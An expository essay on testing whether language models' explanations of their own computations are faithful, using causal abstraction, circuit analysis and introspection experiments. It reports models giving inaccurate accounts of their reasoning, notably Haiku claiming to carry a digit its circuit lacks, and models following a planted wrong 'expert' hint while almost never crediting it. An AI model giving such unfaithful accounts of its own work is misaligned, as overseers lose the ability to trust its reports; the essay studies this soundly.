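
After the swap, the rest of the network behaves as if neither pair matches, so the answer becomes 1, as the circuit predicts. Both original inputs give 0, so the 1 can't have come from copying either answer.

The match holds only for values that actual inputs produce in the units. Suppose we set h₁ to 1,000 by hand, with h₂ at 0 and the second pair still differing by 1. Both pairs now differ, so the circuit outputs 1, but y is 999 − 0.99 × 1,001 = 8.01, which counts as 0. Interchange interventions avoid this because they copy in only states that some input produces.

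### Scoring an imperfect match

Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network and the description give the same output. The small network has 16 possible inputs, so there are 256 combinations of base and source for B₁, and under the map above the outputs match in all of them.

A mistaken map can also score fairly well. If someone took h₁ alone to be B₁ and swapped only that unit, the output would match the circuit's in 176 of the 256 cases, or 69%. With no swap, it would match in 50%.

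Real networks are harder to align than this one, because training usually spreads a variable across many overlapping units. Geiger and colleagues describe a trained network that solved the same task, but researchers found no set of units in it that corresponded to B₁. They found a match after rotating the activations to describe the same state along different axes. Their method, distributed alignment search, keeps the network and the description fixed and trains the rotation until swapping values along some of the new axes has the effects the description predicts.

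Few descriptions fit a trained network perfectly. A network might compare every pair correctly except one, which it wrongly treats as equal. Strictly speaking, it implements a different circuit with that mistake built in. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler circuit, without the mistake, may still explain more, and that we can then say the network misrepresented that pair. This seems right for self-explanations too, since "I carried the 1" fairly describes a pupil who carries but sometimes slips.

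### Carrying as a causal model

Claude 3.5 Haiku's report that it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens is precise enough to write as a causal model. Let T₁ and O₁ be the tens and ones digits of the first number, and T₂ and O₂ those of the second. Then

- S = O₁ + O₂, the sum of the ones
- U = the last digit of S
- K = 1 if S is 10 or more, and 0 otherwise
- V = T₁ + T₂ + K, the sum of the tens
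- Answer = 10V + U

For 36+59, S is 15, U is 5, K is 1 and V is 9, which gives 95. K is the carry.

The most direct test is to run the network on 36+59 and replace whatever represents K with its value from 32+51, a sum that needs no carry. The model predicts that the answer will change from 95 to 85, because the ones digit should stay the same and the tens digit should drop by one. The reverse swap should turn 83 into 93. If such swaps worked across many sums, they would be good evidence that the network carries.

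Researchers should score only pairs of sums that differ in their carry. Of the 100 combinations of two ones digits, 45 produce a carry, so two sums chosen at random will agree on the carry 50.5% of the time. When they agree, the swap is predicted to change nothing, so swapping completely irrelevant activations would pass the test.

Another swap would distinguish the school method from the circuit that researchers found in Haiku, which combines a rough estimate of the total with a separately computed last digit. This swap replaces the sum of the ones in 36+59, which is 15, with the sum of the ones in 32+51, which is 3. In the school method, this changes the last digit and removes the carry, so the answer should be 83. In the published circuit, the estimate should stay near 92, so the answer should be 93. Using 34+58 as the source would not distinguish the two, because its ones add up to 12,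 which still carries, and the answer should be 92 under both.

The swaps by Dalton and by Baeumel and colleagues come closest to the first of these tests, but they were done on other models and did not locate a carry that those models use. The experiments on Haiku's sum did not test 83 against 93, although the rough estimate survived, which suggests 93.

A failed swap does not show that the network lacks a carry, because the carry may be somewhere else or in another form. Researchers can search more places with more flexible maps, but with a flexible enough map they will find a carry in almost any network.

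### A rock that adds

Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that simple accounts of implementation make it trivial. As Geiger and colleagues explain, they were criticizing the idea that a system implements a computation if we can map its successive states onto the computation's. Suppose we label the states of a rock warming in the sun at nine, ten and eleven o'clock "added the ones", "carried the 1" and "added the tens". On this view, the rock has used the school method of addition.

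David Chalmers answered in 1996 that a computation's states have parts. Each part must correspond to a part of the system, and the system's parts must affect one another as the computation's parts do. The rock fails this requirement because nothing in it would have happened differently if the inputs had been 2 and 1 instead of 1 and 1.

Causal abstraction builds in this answer, since its equation covers what happens under interventions, but it still leaves open which maps to allow. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a system that computes B₁ and then computes the final answer, C, directly from all four inputs. The system has no separate state for B₂, but B₂ equals XNOR(B₁, C), and a map that uses this formula makes the original circuit an abstraction of the system. This map requires a strange kind of intervention, because to set B₁ to 1, the experimenter must also rewrite the rule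 that produces C.

We could use the same trick to find a carry in Haiku by defining the carry as the leading digit of the total minus the 3 and the 5. This is an exact version of the defence that counts any source of the extra ten as carrying.

### Every algorithm in every network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the problem is general. If the alignment map can be any reversible function of each layer's activations, then any algorithm is a causal abstraction of any network, tested with interchange interventions, under five assumptions:

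1. The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. In every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
4. The algorithm fits in the network, with room for its steps in the right order and at least one unit left over in each layer.
5. The network gives the correct outputs for the task.

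The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that randomly initialised transformers, the usual architecture for language models, almost certainly satisfy the second if we ignore rounding. They concede that the third can fail in theory but say that language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

The proof works because the activations in each layer still identify the input. A complicated enough map can use this information to compute what the algorithm would output after a swap, then put the network into a state that produces that output. The map itself therefore performs the algorithm's computation. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

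For a model that meets the assumptions, "I carried the 1" would then be true under some map, but so would "I rounded 59 up to 60 and took 1 off". In Marr's terms, claims about the network's algorithm lose nearly all their content, but claims about which problem it solves can still fail. The fifth assumption requires the network and the algorithm to give the same answers, so a network that multiplies does not implement addition. The fourth assumption also excludes some procedures, such as counting to 95 one step at a time, which would need a separate layer for each step.

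### Aligning an algorithm with an untrained network

The theorem proves that such maps exist but not that anyone could find them, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map. The simplest matched variables with individual neurons. Linear maps allowed rotations, and non-linear maps were invertible neural networks.

The first experiment used a small network that had learned to compare pairs, with each item given as four numbers. The match between the network and the XNOR algorithm was almost perfect in every layer with non-linear maps, but with linear maps it was much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones. A researcher who used only linear maps might have concluded that the network makes its comparisons early and then discards them. The non-linear maps even scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

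One algorithm, which copies the first item into a variable and then computes the answer in one step, scored about 50% with every kind of map. Geiger and colleagues cite the difficulty of learning these maps as a sign of how contrived the maps are, but this applies only to that algorithm. Sutter and colleagues suspect that even in that case the map was just too small, since the activations seem to identify the first item.

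They also tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other name. Only the two larger models learned to do this. Yet the non-linear maps scored 100% on untrained models of every size, so the skill must have come from the maps.

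This makes a high score weak evidence unless we know how powerful the map was. Researchers had faced a similar problem with probes, the classifiers they train to read information from activations. A powerful probe may learn the task instead of revealing what the network uses. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers never settled how complex a probe should be.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's consequence that a network implements every algorithm that can be mapped onto it, because each map would in principle let an experimenter fully control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such claim is a good explanation. Their notion of implementation is too broad for judging self-explanations, because someone who asks a model how it added two numbers learns nothing from an answer that would have been true whichever method it named.

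### Restricting the map

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps. A network's later layers can plausibly use information in this form easily, since each layer starts by taking weighted sums. In the largest Pythia model, the linear maps' score rose roughly as the model learned the task, while the most powerful non-linear map scored nearly 100% throughout training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but admit they can't formally justify their intuition that it favours linear maps. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned some of the task too.

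Networks may also store some variables in a non-linear form. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence by encoding each symbol in the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in the vector's size. They knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model. Llama places numbers on circles, but a linear map can pick out the plane in which a circle lies, so this is not a counterexample.

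A linear restriction excludes some contrived maps, such as the one that recovers B₂ from B₁ and C, which requires XNOR, a nonlinear function. It still allows the contrived carry, which needs only subtraction. Suppose a network estimated totals directly, and one layer held the total's leading digit and the two tens digits. A linear map could then define the carry as 9 − 3 − 5, and swapping in a carry of 0 would change the answer from 95 to 85, as it would in the school method. But the network would have found the 9 without carrying. A checker should therefore also require the carry to appear in the network before the total does.

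In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) define a stricter version of causal abstraction that might help. Ordinary causal abstraction compares the effects of interventions. Their version also requires each rule in the description to correspond to its own arrangement of low-level parts. This suits self-explanations that list steps, since "I added the tens" would require some mechanism in the network that adds the tens. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often ordinary examples of abstraction would meet this standard.

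Whatever maps a checker allows, the same search is worth repeating on an untrained copy of the network, and on the trained network for a rival procedure that the model did not report. If the search also finds a carry in random weights, or finds rounding as easily as carrying, a high score does not support the report.

### Testing the map on new inputs

A map that has only memorised answers should fail on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Sutter and colleagues trained the map for the mango task on one set of names and tested it on another, and it scored low. In their main experiments, where the test sentences were new but the names were not, the maps did very well. So holding back random examples is not enough, and the test has to change whatever the map could have memorised.

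For the addition report, researchers could train the map on sums whose ones digits run from 0 to 7 and test it on sums that contain an 8 or a 9. They could also test it in other settings. Haiku uses part of its addition circuit to work out the year of a journal volume, so a real carry should probably appear there too.

Geiger and colleagues think good explanations differ from contrived ones mainly in how well they generalize. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of pictures are alike, and we think she does it by comparing the pairs separately. We should then expect her to succeed with arrows pointing up and down. If she can't, she was probably using something narrower than a general idea of sameness. They cite work in which finding a model's internal variables using only linear maps helped predict how the model would handle new versions of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead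 of Canadian dollars.

Testing the map on new inputs is a better remedy than restricting it, because it tests what we want from an explanation without assuming how networks store information. However, success on new inputs shows only that the map works for inputs of that kind. In the small XNOR network, the mistaken map that uses h₁ alone works perfectly as long as the first pair is never (0, 1), so tests that leave out that pair can't reveal the mistake.

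### Finding where a description fails

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a method for finding such gaps. They keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly and test swaps between them in both directions. They then look for a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs pass, and train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to it. Applied to the map that uses h₁ alone, the method should separate the 12 inputs whose first pair is not 0, 1 from the 4 whose first pair is 0, 1. Swaps always work within each group and mostly fail between the two, which points to the missing unit.

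In their first example, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, to judge whether "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃" is true, where each o is a simple claim about whether two items in the input are the same or different. Early in the model, they found a state that seemed to represent the final answer, with an accuracy of about 78%. The swaps worked mainly when "o₁ and o₂" was false. In those cases the answer is just o₃, so a state that tracked only o₃ could be mistaken for one that represented the answer. They then added "o₁ and o₂" to the description as a separate variable, repeated the procedure, and recovered the full structure of the task.

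This is particularly useful for self-explanations because they usually concern one occasion. From an average score of 78% for "I carried the 1", we could not tell whether the network carried when it added 36 and 59. If the failures all came from sums without a carry, the report could still be right about this sum. Almost any description will fit some inputs, so we risk choosing inputs to suit the description. The classifier reduces this risk because it has to predict beforehand where the description will work.

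*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more than thirty measures of causal abstraction could distinguish correct high-level descriptions of a system from incorrect versions. It used ten systems whose correct descriptions are known, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, and the MOS 6502 chip that Jonas and Kording had studied. Measures based on interventions did best. Six further experiments each introduced a subtle flaw into the description, and interchange intervention accuracy detected only two of the six flaws.

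One reason is that interchange intervention accuracy compares only outputs, so it can miss errors in the intermediate steps. It also doesn't test the parts of the system that the description leaves out. Méloux and colleagues propose a measure, the Causal Abstraction Error, that also disturbs those parts. If disturbing them changes the result, the description has left out something that matters. The measure detected all six flaws. For a report about carrying, it would require researchers to disturb any activity they hadn't matched to a step of the school method, including activity they couldn't interpret.

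In most of the systems, about 30 interventions were enough to tell a correct description from an incorrect one. Rarer errors take proportionally more tests to find. If a description is wrong on one sum in a hundred, a checker needs about 300 random tests to have a 95% chance of catching an error.

The new measure does not solve the problem that the theorem raised, because it evaluates a description together with an alignment map that someone has already chosen. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently complex map could still pass. The verdict that Haiku did not carry the 1 therefore also depends on not counting a carry worked out backwards from the total. Excluding such a carry is reasonable, since the user asked how the model got to 95, and a carry defined in terms of the total can't have helped it get there.

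## When several circuits or algorithms fit the same behaviour

The verdict that Claude 3.5 Haiku did not carry the 1 comes from comparing its report with one published circuit. If a second circuit explained the sum equally well and did contain a carry, the verdict would depend on which circuit the researchers happened to find. Researchers usually refer to "the circuit" for a task, as if there were only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested that assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to search almost completely.

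### 45,702 explanations of one small network

Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network has two hidden layers of three units each and one output, with 18 connections. They looked for explanations using both strategies that researchers apply to larger models.

One strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit by deleting everything outside it and running the rest on the test inputs. They found 85 perfect circuits, meaning ones that always gave the right answer. To find what each unit in these circuits might be computing, they worked forward from the inputs, looking for cut-offs between the unit's high and low activations that made it behave exactly like a logic gate, such as AND or OR. The circuits had an average of 535.8 complete sets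 of gate labels each, or 45,543 in total.

The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler gates, and the researchers tried two. For each, they searched for groups of units that could represent the intermediate gates, and tested these groups with interchange interventions. A mapping from gates to units was perfect if every swap had the effect the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm, after leaving out those that a more complete mapping already covered.

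Most of these explanations are incompatible in Méloux and colleagues' sense, meaning that they name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. Anderson had proved something similar for theories of mental imagery, but nobody could look inside his subjects, while Méloux and colleagues could examine every unit. They also needed only a cut-off to label each unit, rather than the unrestricted alignment maps that can fit any algorithm to any network.

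### One unit that passes for two gates

An appendix lists some competing explanations of another XOR network of the same size. In one circuit, a single unit can be read as two different gates, depending on the cut-off above which its activation counts as 1. With a cut-off of −0.003, the unit counts as 1 unless both inputs are 1, and with a cut-off of 0.321, it counts as 1 only if neither input is. Its activation must therefore be lowest when both inputs are 1, higher when one is, and highest when neither is. Another unit in the same layer works the same way. In half of the circuit's 24 interpretations, the first unit detects "not both" and the other detects "neither", and in the other half the roles are reversed.

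This makes the huge totals less alarming. The unit carries something like a count of the inputs that are 0, and each gate is a simplification of that count. Méloux and colleagues allowed only two-valued labels, so some of the conflict between explanations comes from the choice of labels.

The interventions also ruled out most of the candidate algorithms, since only four of 56 had perfect mappings to this network. One of the four checks that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. Another checks that the inputs are neither both 1 nor both 0. Few people would call these different explanations. The other two make one of the checks twice. None of the four checks whether one particular input is 1 while the other is 0, which is another common way to compute XOR. So if this network could give the explanation "I checked that they weren't both on and weren't both off", all four algorithms would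 support it.

### Larger networks and more tasks

The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two units each to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit figures are undercounts because the researchers searched only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

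Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three units per hidden layer to compute up to six logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then showed no statistically significant change. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which use the same weights for many tasks.

The researchers trained a network with about 117,000 connections to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. It was too large to search completely, so they searched only its last few layers, which have three units or fewer. These layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits, each of which could complete any working circuit in the earlier layers.

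These results are weak evidence about a language model doing addition. XOR has four possible inputs, so a wrong account of an intermediate step could fail on only 16 combinations of base and source inputs. Adding two numbers below 100 has 10,000 possible inputs, which give 100 million combinations. But a language model also has vastly more places where a circuit could be, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear at scale, but argue that someone would have to show why.

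### Seventy-five circuits for copying a word

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same problem in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt is a string of unrelated words in which a run of five words appears twice. The model should continue with the word that followed the run the first time.

The researchers drew the words from four frequency ranges, from fairly rare to very common, and added a control condition that sampled words according to how often they occur. They made three sets of prompts for each of the five conditions and extracted one circuit per set from each model, which gave 75 circuits. The extraction method goes through the connections between a model's components. It replaces the signal one component sends to another with the signal that component would send if the prompt contained no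 repetition, and drops the connection if the model's output hardly changes.

In the largest model, two circuits from different frequency ranges had on average only 37% of their combined connections in common. Two circuits from the same frequency range had only 39% in common, so most of the difference came from repeating the extraction. In all but the smallest model, the circuits for rarer words were also larger. Together, the low overlap and the larger circuits could easily be misread as evidence that the models copy rare words by a special method.

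The circuits also did nearly the same job. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections that all five conditions shared and added those found in only one condition. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the condition the added connections came from and by 73 points on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. In those models, the researchers also swapped the internal state at the end of the prompt between rare-word and common-word prompts. The output followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same frequency range.

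The circuits transferred imperfectly between common and rarer words. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words scored 92% on common words, but circuits for common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. A second task, in which the models had to match a verb to its subject, gives this explanation some support, because the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger there and the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

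They found one difference with rare words, which is that the models settle on their answer in later layers. This evidence would count against a model's claim that it used a different method for rare words. If a model said "The rare words took me longer", that would have some basis, as long as "longer" means more layers.

### Keeping a connection or keeping a component

How well a circuit seems to work also depends on how strictly researchers isolate it. Suppose a circuit includes the connection from component A to component B. Edge-level evaluation keeps that connection but cuts A's other connections unless the circuit includes them too. Source-level evaluation keeps everything A sends to any component. Most studies use source-level evaluation, which is more lenient.

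Bayat Makou and colleagues compared source-level and edge-level evaluation on the connections that all five conditions shared. In the largest model, source-level accuracy was 85 percentage points higher. The shared connections looked almost sufficient at the source level only because that more lenient test let through many other connections that weren't in the circuit. Before marking a report wrong because it disagrees with a circuit, a checker should therefore find out which evaluation the circuit passed. If it passed only the source-level one, the step that the report describes might run through a connection that the circuit leaves out.

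Finding no functional difference would mean little if the method couldn't detect one. As a positive control, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of these the rules relied on different parts of the model. Switching off attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) impaired copying but not recall, while switching off multi-layer perceptrons impaired recall but not copying.

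The method detected the difference in all six models. Circuits for different rules shared 21% of their connections, compared with 79% for repeated extractions of the same rule, and connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other. This makes the copying result more convincing, although the control used tiny models with two deliberately separate rules. Overlapping mechanisms in a language model could be harder to separate. The study also doesn't cover circuits made of features, such as Haiku's, and it's an open question whether these vary as much.

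### Different circuits or different algorithms

The Pythia circuits differ in their connections but appear to carry out the same algorithm. If one of these models said "I found where this sequence appeared before and copied the next word", that explanation would fit every circuit. The choice between circuits would matter only for a report about the parts, such as one that named a particular attention head. The lobster networks similarly produce the same rhythm with different synapses. Biologists call this degeneracy, and Bayat Makou and colleagues borrow the term.

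The problem is more serious when the rival accounts name different algorithms. Suppose one account of how a model adds includes a carry, another combines a rough estimate with a last digit, and both have passed every test so far. There is then no settled fact for checking the model's report that "I carried the 1". Further tests might show which account is right. But both might be right, because a network can run two procedures side by side, and in that case the report would be true but incomplete.

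Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish between an extraction method that gives unstable results, a computation that several small circuits can reproduce, and a model that has several independent pathways. These possibilities are hard to tell apart by counting circuits. Their evidence directly supports the first two. It is consistent with independent pathways, but demonstrating them would require disabling several circuits together. So a checker who has two circuits for one behaviour should not assume that the model has two mechanisms.

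### Whether one explanation is necessary

Méloux and colleagues consider a pragmatic reply to their own result. If an explanation lets people predict and control a network, it may not matter that other explanations would too.

Two leading interpretability teams now choose their research more pragmatically. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could directly help to solve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. That team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. A complete account has proven difficult, and the team now puts more effort into research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, and into describing models "at different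 levels of abstraction". Safety work also needs interpretability now because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and people who investigate a model's misbehaviour want to know what it was "thinking" at the time.

In the study of Haiku, which Lindsey also led, the graphs were satisfying for only a minority of prompts. Even a researcher who described one mechanism completely might not know whether another description would fit equally well.

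The pragmatic reply is enough for someone who wants to know which sums a model is likely to get wrong, since any account that predicts the errors will do. But if two accounts predict and control the network equally well and the model's report agrees with one of them, a pragmatist has no reason to prefer the other, and so no grounds for calling the report false.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take the stricter view that a network has a single "ur-explanation", an idealised account of how its learned internal structures produce its behaviour. Another explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations, layer by layer. On this view, there is always a correct account to score a report against, even if nobody has found it yet. The view rightly rejects explanations that match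 only the outputs. However, matching the activations may not be enough, because in the XOR unit with two cut-offs, "not both" and "neither" fit the same activations equally well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that what counts as a good explanation depends partly on the interpreter's theories and goals.

Better criteria could still reduce the number of competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, so choosing the simplest circuit is not enough. They suggest that researchers also require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, and test it in several ways.

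*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, which researchers should test against explicit alternatives and report with its uncertainty. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found activity that seemed to track human emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Researchers who search thousands of circuits for one that performs a carry also risk finding a false match. They could test the explanation better by naming a rival in advance, as with the swap that should give 83 under the school method and 93 under the rough-estimate account, and then reporting how often each answer appears.

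In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire offers the more optimistic working hypothesis that most neurons are understandable as they are, even in very large models, and that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. If so, researchers could study a network directly instead of a replacement model, which would remove one source of rival accounts but might not remove the others. The XOR networks still had thousands of explanations, even though their units were few and easy to read.

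### A rule for scoring reports

Until better criteria single out one account, a cautious checker can count a claim as an error only if it conflicts with something that all well-supported accounts of the mechanism share. If every such account supports the claim, the claim is accurate. If some accounts support it and others conflict with it, it is unsettled and shouldn't count for or against the model.

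The rule needs a demanding standard for "well-supported", or anyone could rescue a report by inventing an account that agrees with it. An account should at least predict the effects of interventions on new inputs correctly and fit the trained network much better than an untrained copy. A circuit should also pass edge-level evaluation.

A statement of what the accounts share should describe the process rather than list parts. In the largest Pythia model, the connections common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the circuits' performance. A checker who looked only at those connections would wrongly conclude that the circuits have very little in common, when they all seem to copy in the same way.

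The table applies the rule to some imagined reports and to Haiku's real one.

| Report | What the accounts say | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: "I found the earlier sequence and copied the next word" | All the circuits seem to do this | Accurate |
| Pythia: "I copied the rare words by a different method" | Circuits for rare and common words do nearly the same job | Error, on present evidence |
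| XOR network: "I checked that they weren't both on and weren't both off" | All four algorithms include these checks | Accurate |
| XOR network: "This unit told me that neither was on" | Half the interpretations of one circuit give that job to another unit | Unsettled |
| Haiku: "Carried the 1" | The one published circuit has no carry | Error, unless a well-supported rival has one |

Haiku's report is the hardest case because there is only one published account and no other to compare it with. But the interventions on Haiku limit the possible alternatives, since an account with a carry would have to explain why suppressing the last-digit path didn't disturb the estimate of the total. Nobody has proposed such an account, so it is reasonable to keep counting "carried the 1" as an error for now.

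The rule can become more lenient as researchers look harder for rival accounts, because each new account that passes the tests can turn an error into an unsettled claim. A model whose mechanisms researchers have studied closely may therefore appear to make fewer errors than one they have barely examined. Anyone who publishes an error rate for self-explanations should also report how many rival accounts they looked for and how many claims they left unsettled.

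## Whether a report is caused by the state it describes

A model's report about itself may be a guess even if it agrees with every well-supported account of the model's mechanism. A cash register could have the words "I add from right to left and carry" printed on its side. The words could be true, but they would not be grounded in the register's adding mechanism, because they would stay the same if a mechanic fitted a different one.

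Marr's levels don't show whether a report was caused by the state it describes, because they sort descriptions by what they claim, whoever wrote them. Multiple realizability doesn't show this either, and it makes lucky guesses easier, because the more mechanisms would make "I added the numbers" true, the more likely a model is to be right when it says so without knowing anything about its mechanism. Causal abstraction also tests only the description, so a stranger's account of the network would get the same score as an identical one from the model.

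In *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) think grounding matters because a grounded report, one caused by the state it describes, is more likely to stay accurate in situations unlike any the model has met in training. Researchers can test for grounding by changing the internal state and seeing whether the report changes too, but the intervention may affect the report by another route. For example, training a model to take risks might make it gamble and separately teach it the sentence "I am risk-seeking". The report would be correct and would have changed along with the state, but the state would not have caused it. Morris and Plunkett call this causal bypassing.

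Some researchers require more than grounding to call a report introspective. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also requires the influence to stay inside the model. This excludes a model that infers that it is fixated on a topic by rereading its own replies, since any reader could do the same. The model must also register the state before describing it. Suppose researchers stimulate neurons that make a model say "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It may start with an ordinary opening, "I am thinking about", and then add "love" because of the stimulation. The state would have caused the report, but the model need not have recognised the state first.

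Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan, quoted in *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, proposed that an accurate self-report is introspective if a causal process links it to the state it describes. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Lederman and colleagues argue against this proposal that the model must have access that outsiders lack. Models can sometimes work out their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choice is, but Song and colleagues object that a third party could do the same. This comparison with observers, which Nisbett and Wilson also used, is a useful check, though an outsider's success doesn't prove that the model was guessing.

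### Preferences learned from choices

Atkinson and colleagues tested for grounding by giving a model preferences that nobody could guess, using a task they adapted from a 2025 study by Dillon Plunkett and others. The model chooses on behalf of invented customers, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each option has five attributes, and each customer has a hidden weight for every attribute, drawn at random and scaled so that the largest is 100 or −100. An option's value is the weighted sum of its attributes, as in the study of people choosing homes and films, with each attribute scaled from 0 to 1 across its range. If Samsa's weights are −100 for noise and 50 for capacity, and two machines match on the other three attributes, a machine with noise at 0.8 and capacity at 0.6 scores −50 on these two. A machine with noise at 0.3 and capacity at 0.2 scores −20, so it is the correct choice.

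The researchers trained models on such choices for 100 customers without stating any weights. They trained only adapters, which are small sets of parameters added to an existing network. In a separate conversation, they asked each model how heavily it had weighted each attribute. As in the human study, they compared the stated weights with weights fitted to the choices. Here, however, the researchers had set the preferences themselves.

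A 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 learned to choose well long before it could report well. At training step 1,000, its fitted weights correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its stated weights correlated with its fitted weights at only about 0.25. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had received no training in reporting.

Smaller models in the same family also learned to choose well, but their reports did not recover in this way. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, reports ended up negatively correlated with choices, which the researchers can't fully explain. Before any training, all but the smallest model had reported better than chance, probably because common sense guided both their choices and their reports. This is why the researchers used random weights.

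Because the weights were random, the model could not have guessed its preferences from common sense, and separate conversations prevented it from inferring them from its earlier answers. Causal bypassing is still possible, because training could have stored the preferences twice, once for choosing and once for reporting. The researchers therefore examined where in the network the preferences were stored.

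### Moving the preferences to earlier layers

The researchers first removed the adapter from one layer after another, starting from either end of the network, and recorded when the choices and reports stopped following the intended weights. In the later checkpoint, this happened five or six layers earlier. They suggest that a model can report a preference once that preference is stored early enough for the network's existing verbalization machinery to use it.

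To test this, they trained adapters on only some of the 14-billion-parameter model's 40 layers. The model had reported poorly after training on every layer. With adapters on only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, it still chose well and its reports became much more accurate. With adapters on only the later layers, the correlation between reports and choices was about zero or negative, so having fewer weights to train does not explain the improvement.

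This is good evidence that where the preferences are stored affects whether the model can report them. It is weaker evidence that choices and reports use the same stored preferences, because confining the adapter to early layers would also confine any second copy of the preferences to those layers.

To compare the two tasks directly, the researchers next froze the early and late checkpoints and trained a tiny new adapter on each for a customer that neither checkpoint had seen. They repeated this for different customers and kept 32 pairs. Both adapters in a pair chose well, but only the one on the late checkpoint reported accurately.

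They then turned each adapter up gradually from off to full strength and estimated how much each part contributed to the change in the model's output. This gave one list of scores for choosing, a, and another for reporting, b. Attribution similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The similarity score is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions for reporting and choosing. It averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones (the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.16 to 0.36). For the accurate reporters, the most important layer was the 38th in both tasks. For the inaccurate reporters, it was the 38th for reporting but the 49th for choosing, which fits the idea that their reports miss preferences stored in too late a layer.

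These scores only estimate causal effects, so the researchers also switched on just the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task this restored. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate ones to restore the same share of that effect.

These results make a reasonable case that the accurate reporters, as a group, gave grounded reports. But those models were all built on the later checkpoint, so other differences between the checkpoints may have contributed. Among 100 customers within the early checkpoint, higher similarity still went with more accurate reports, but the correlation was only 0.20 and its confidence interval barely excluded zero. The two groups' scores also overlap. A high score supports an individual report, but a low one is little evidence against it. An accurate model with a low score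 might be what the researchers call a "correct confabulator".

The reports also describe something more lasting than a single choice. The model is asked how heavily it weighted each attribute "while making your decision", but it had made no decision in that conversation. At best, its report is based on a stored preference, much as a person might know that she hates small flats without remembering how she chose her current one. A report about one particular sum, such as "I carried the 1", would have to depend on what happened when the model did that sum.

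### An expert's wrong hint

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied explanations of particular answers, using a cause much like the museum curator in the vase example. Each multiple-choice question began with the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always a wrong answer. Without that sentence, the three models tested chose X about 22% of the time. Adding it raised the rate by 64 to 68 percentage points across 2,116 questions.

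After each model answered, Eftekharizadeh asked it why it had chosen that option. Three of the four models credited the expert in under 2% of their explanations, and the fourth, Qwen3-8B, did so in 6.4%. Even Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert more often when it had resisted the hint (16.7%) than when it had followed it (3.1%).

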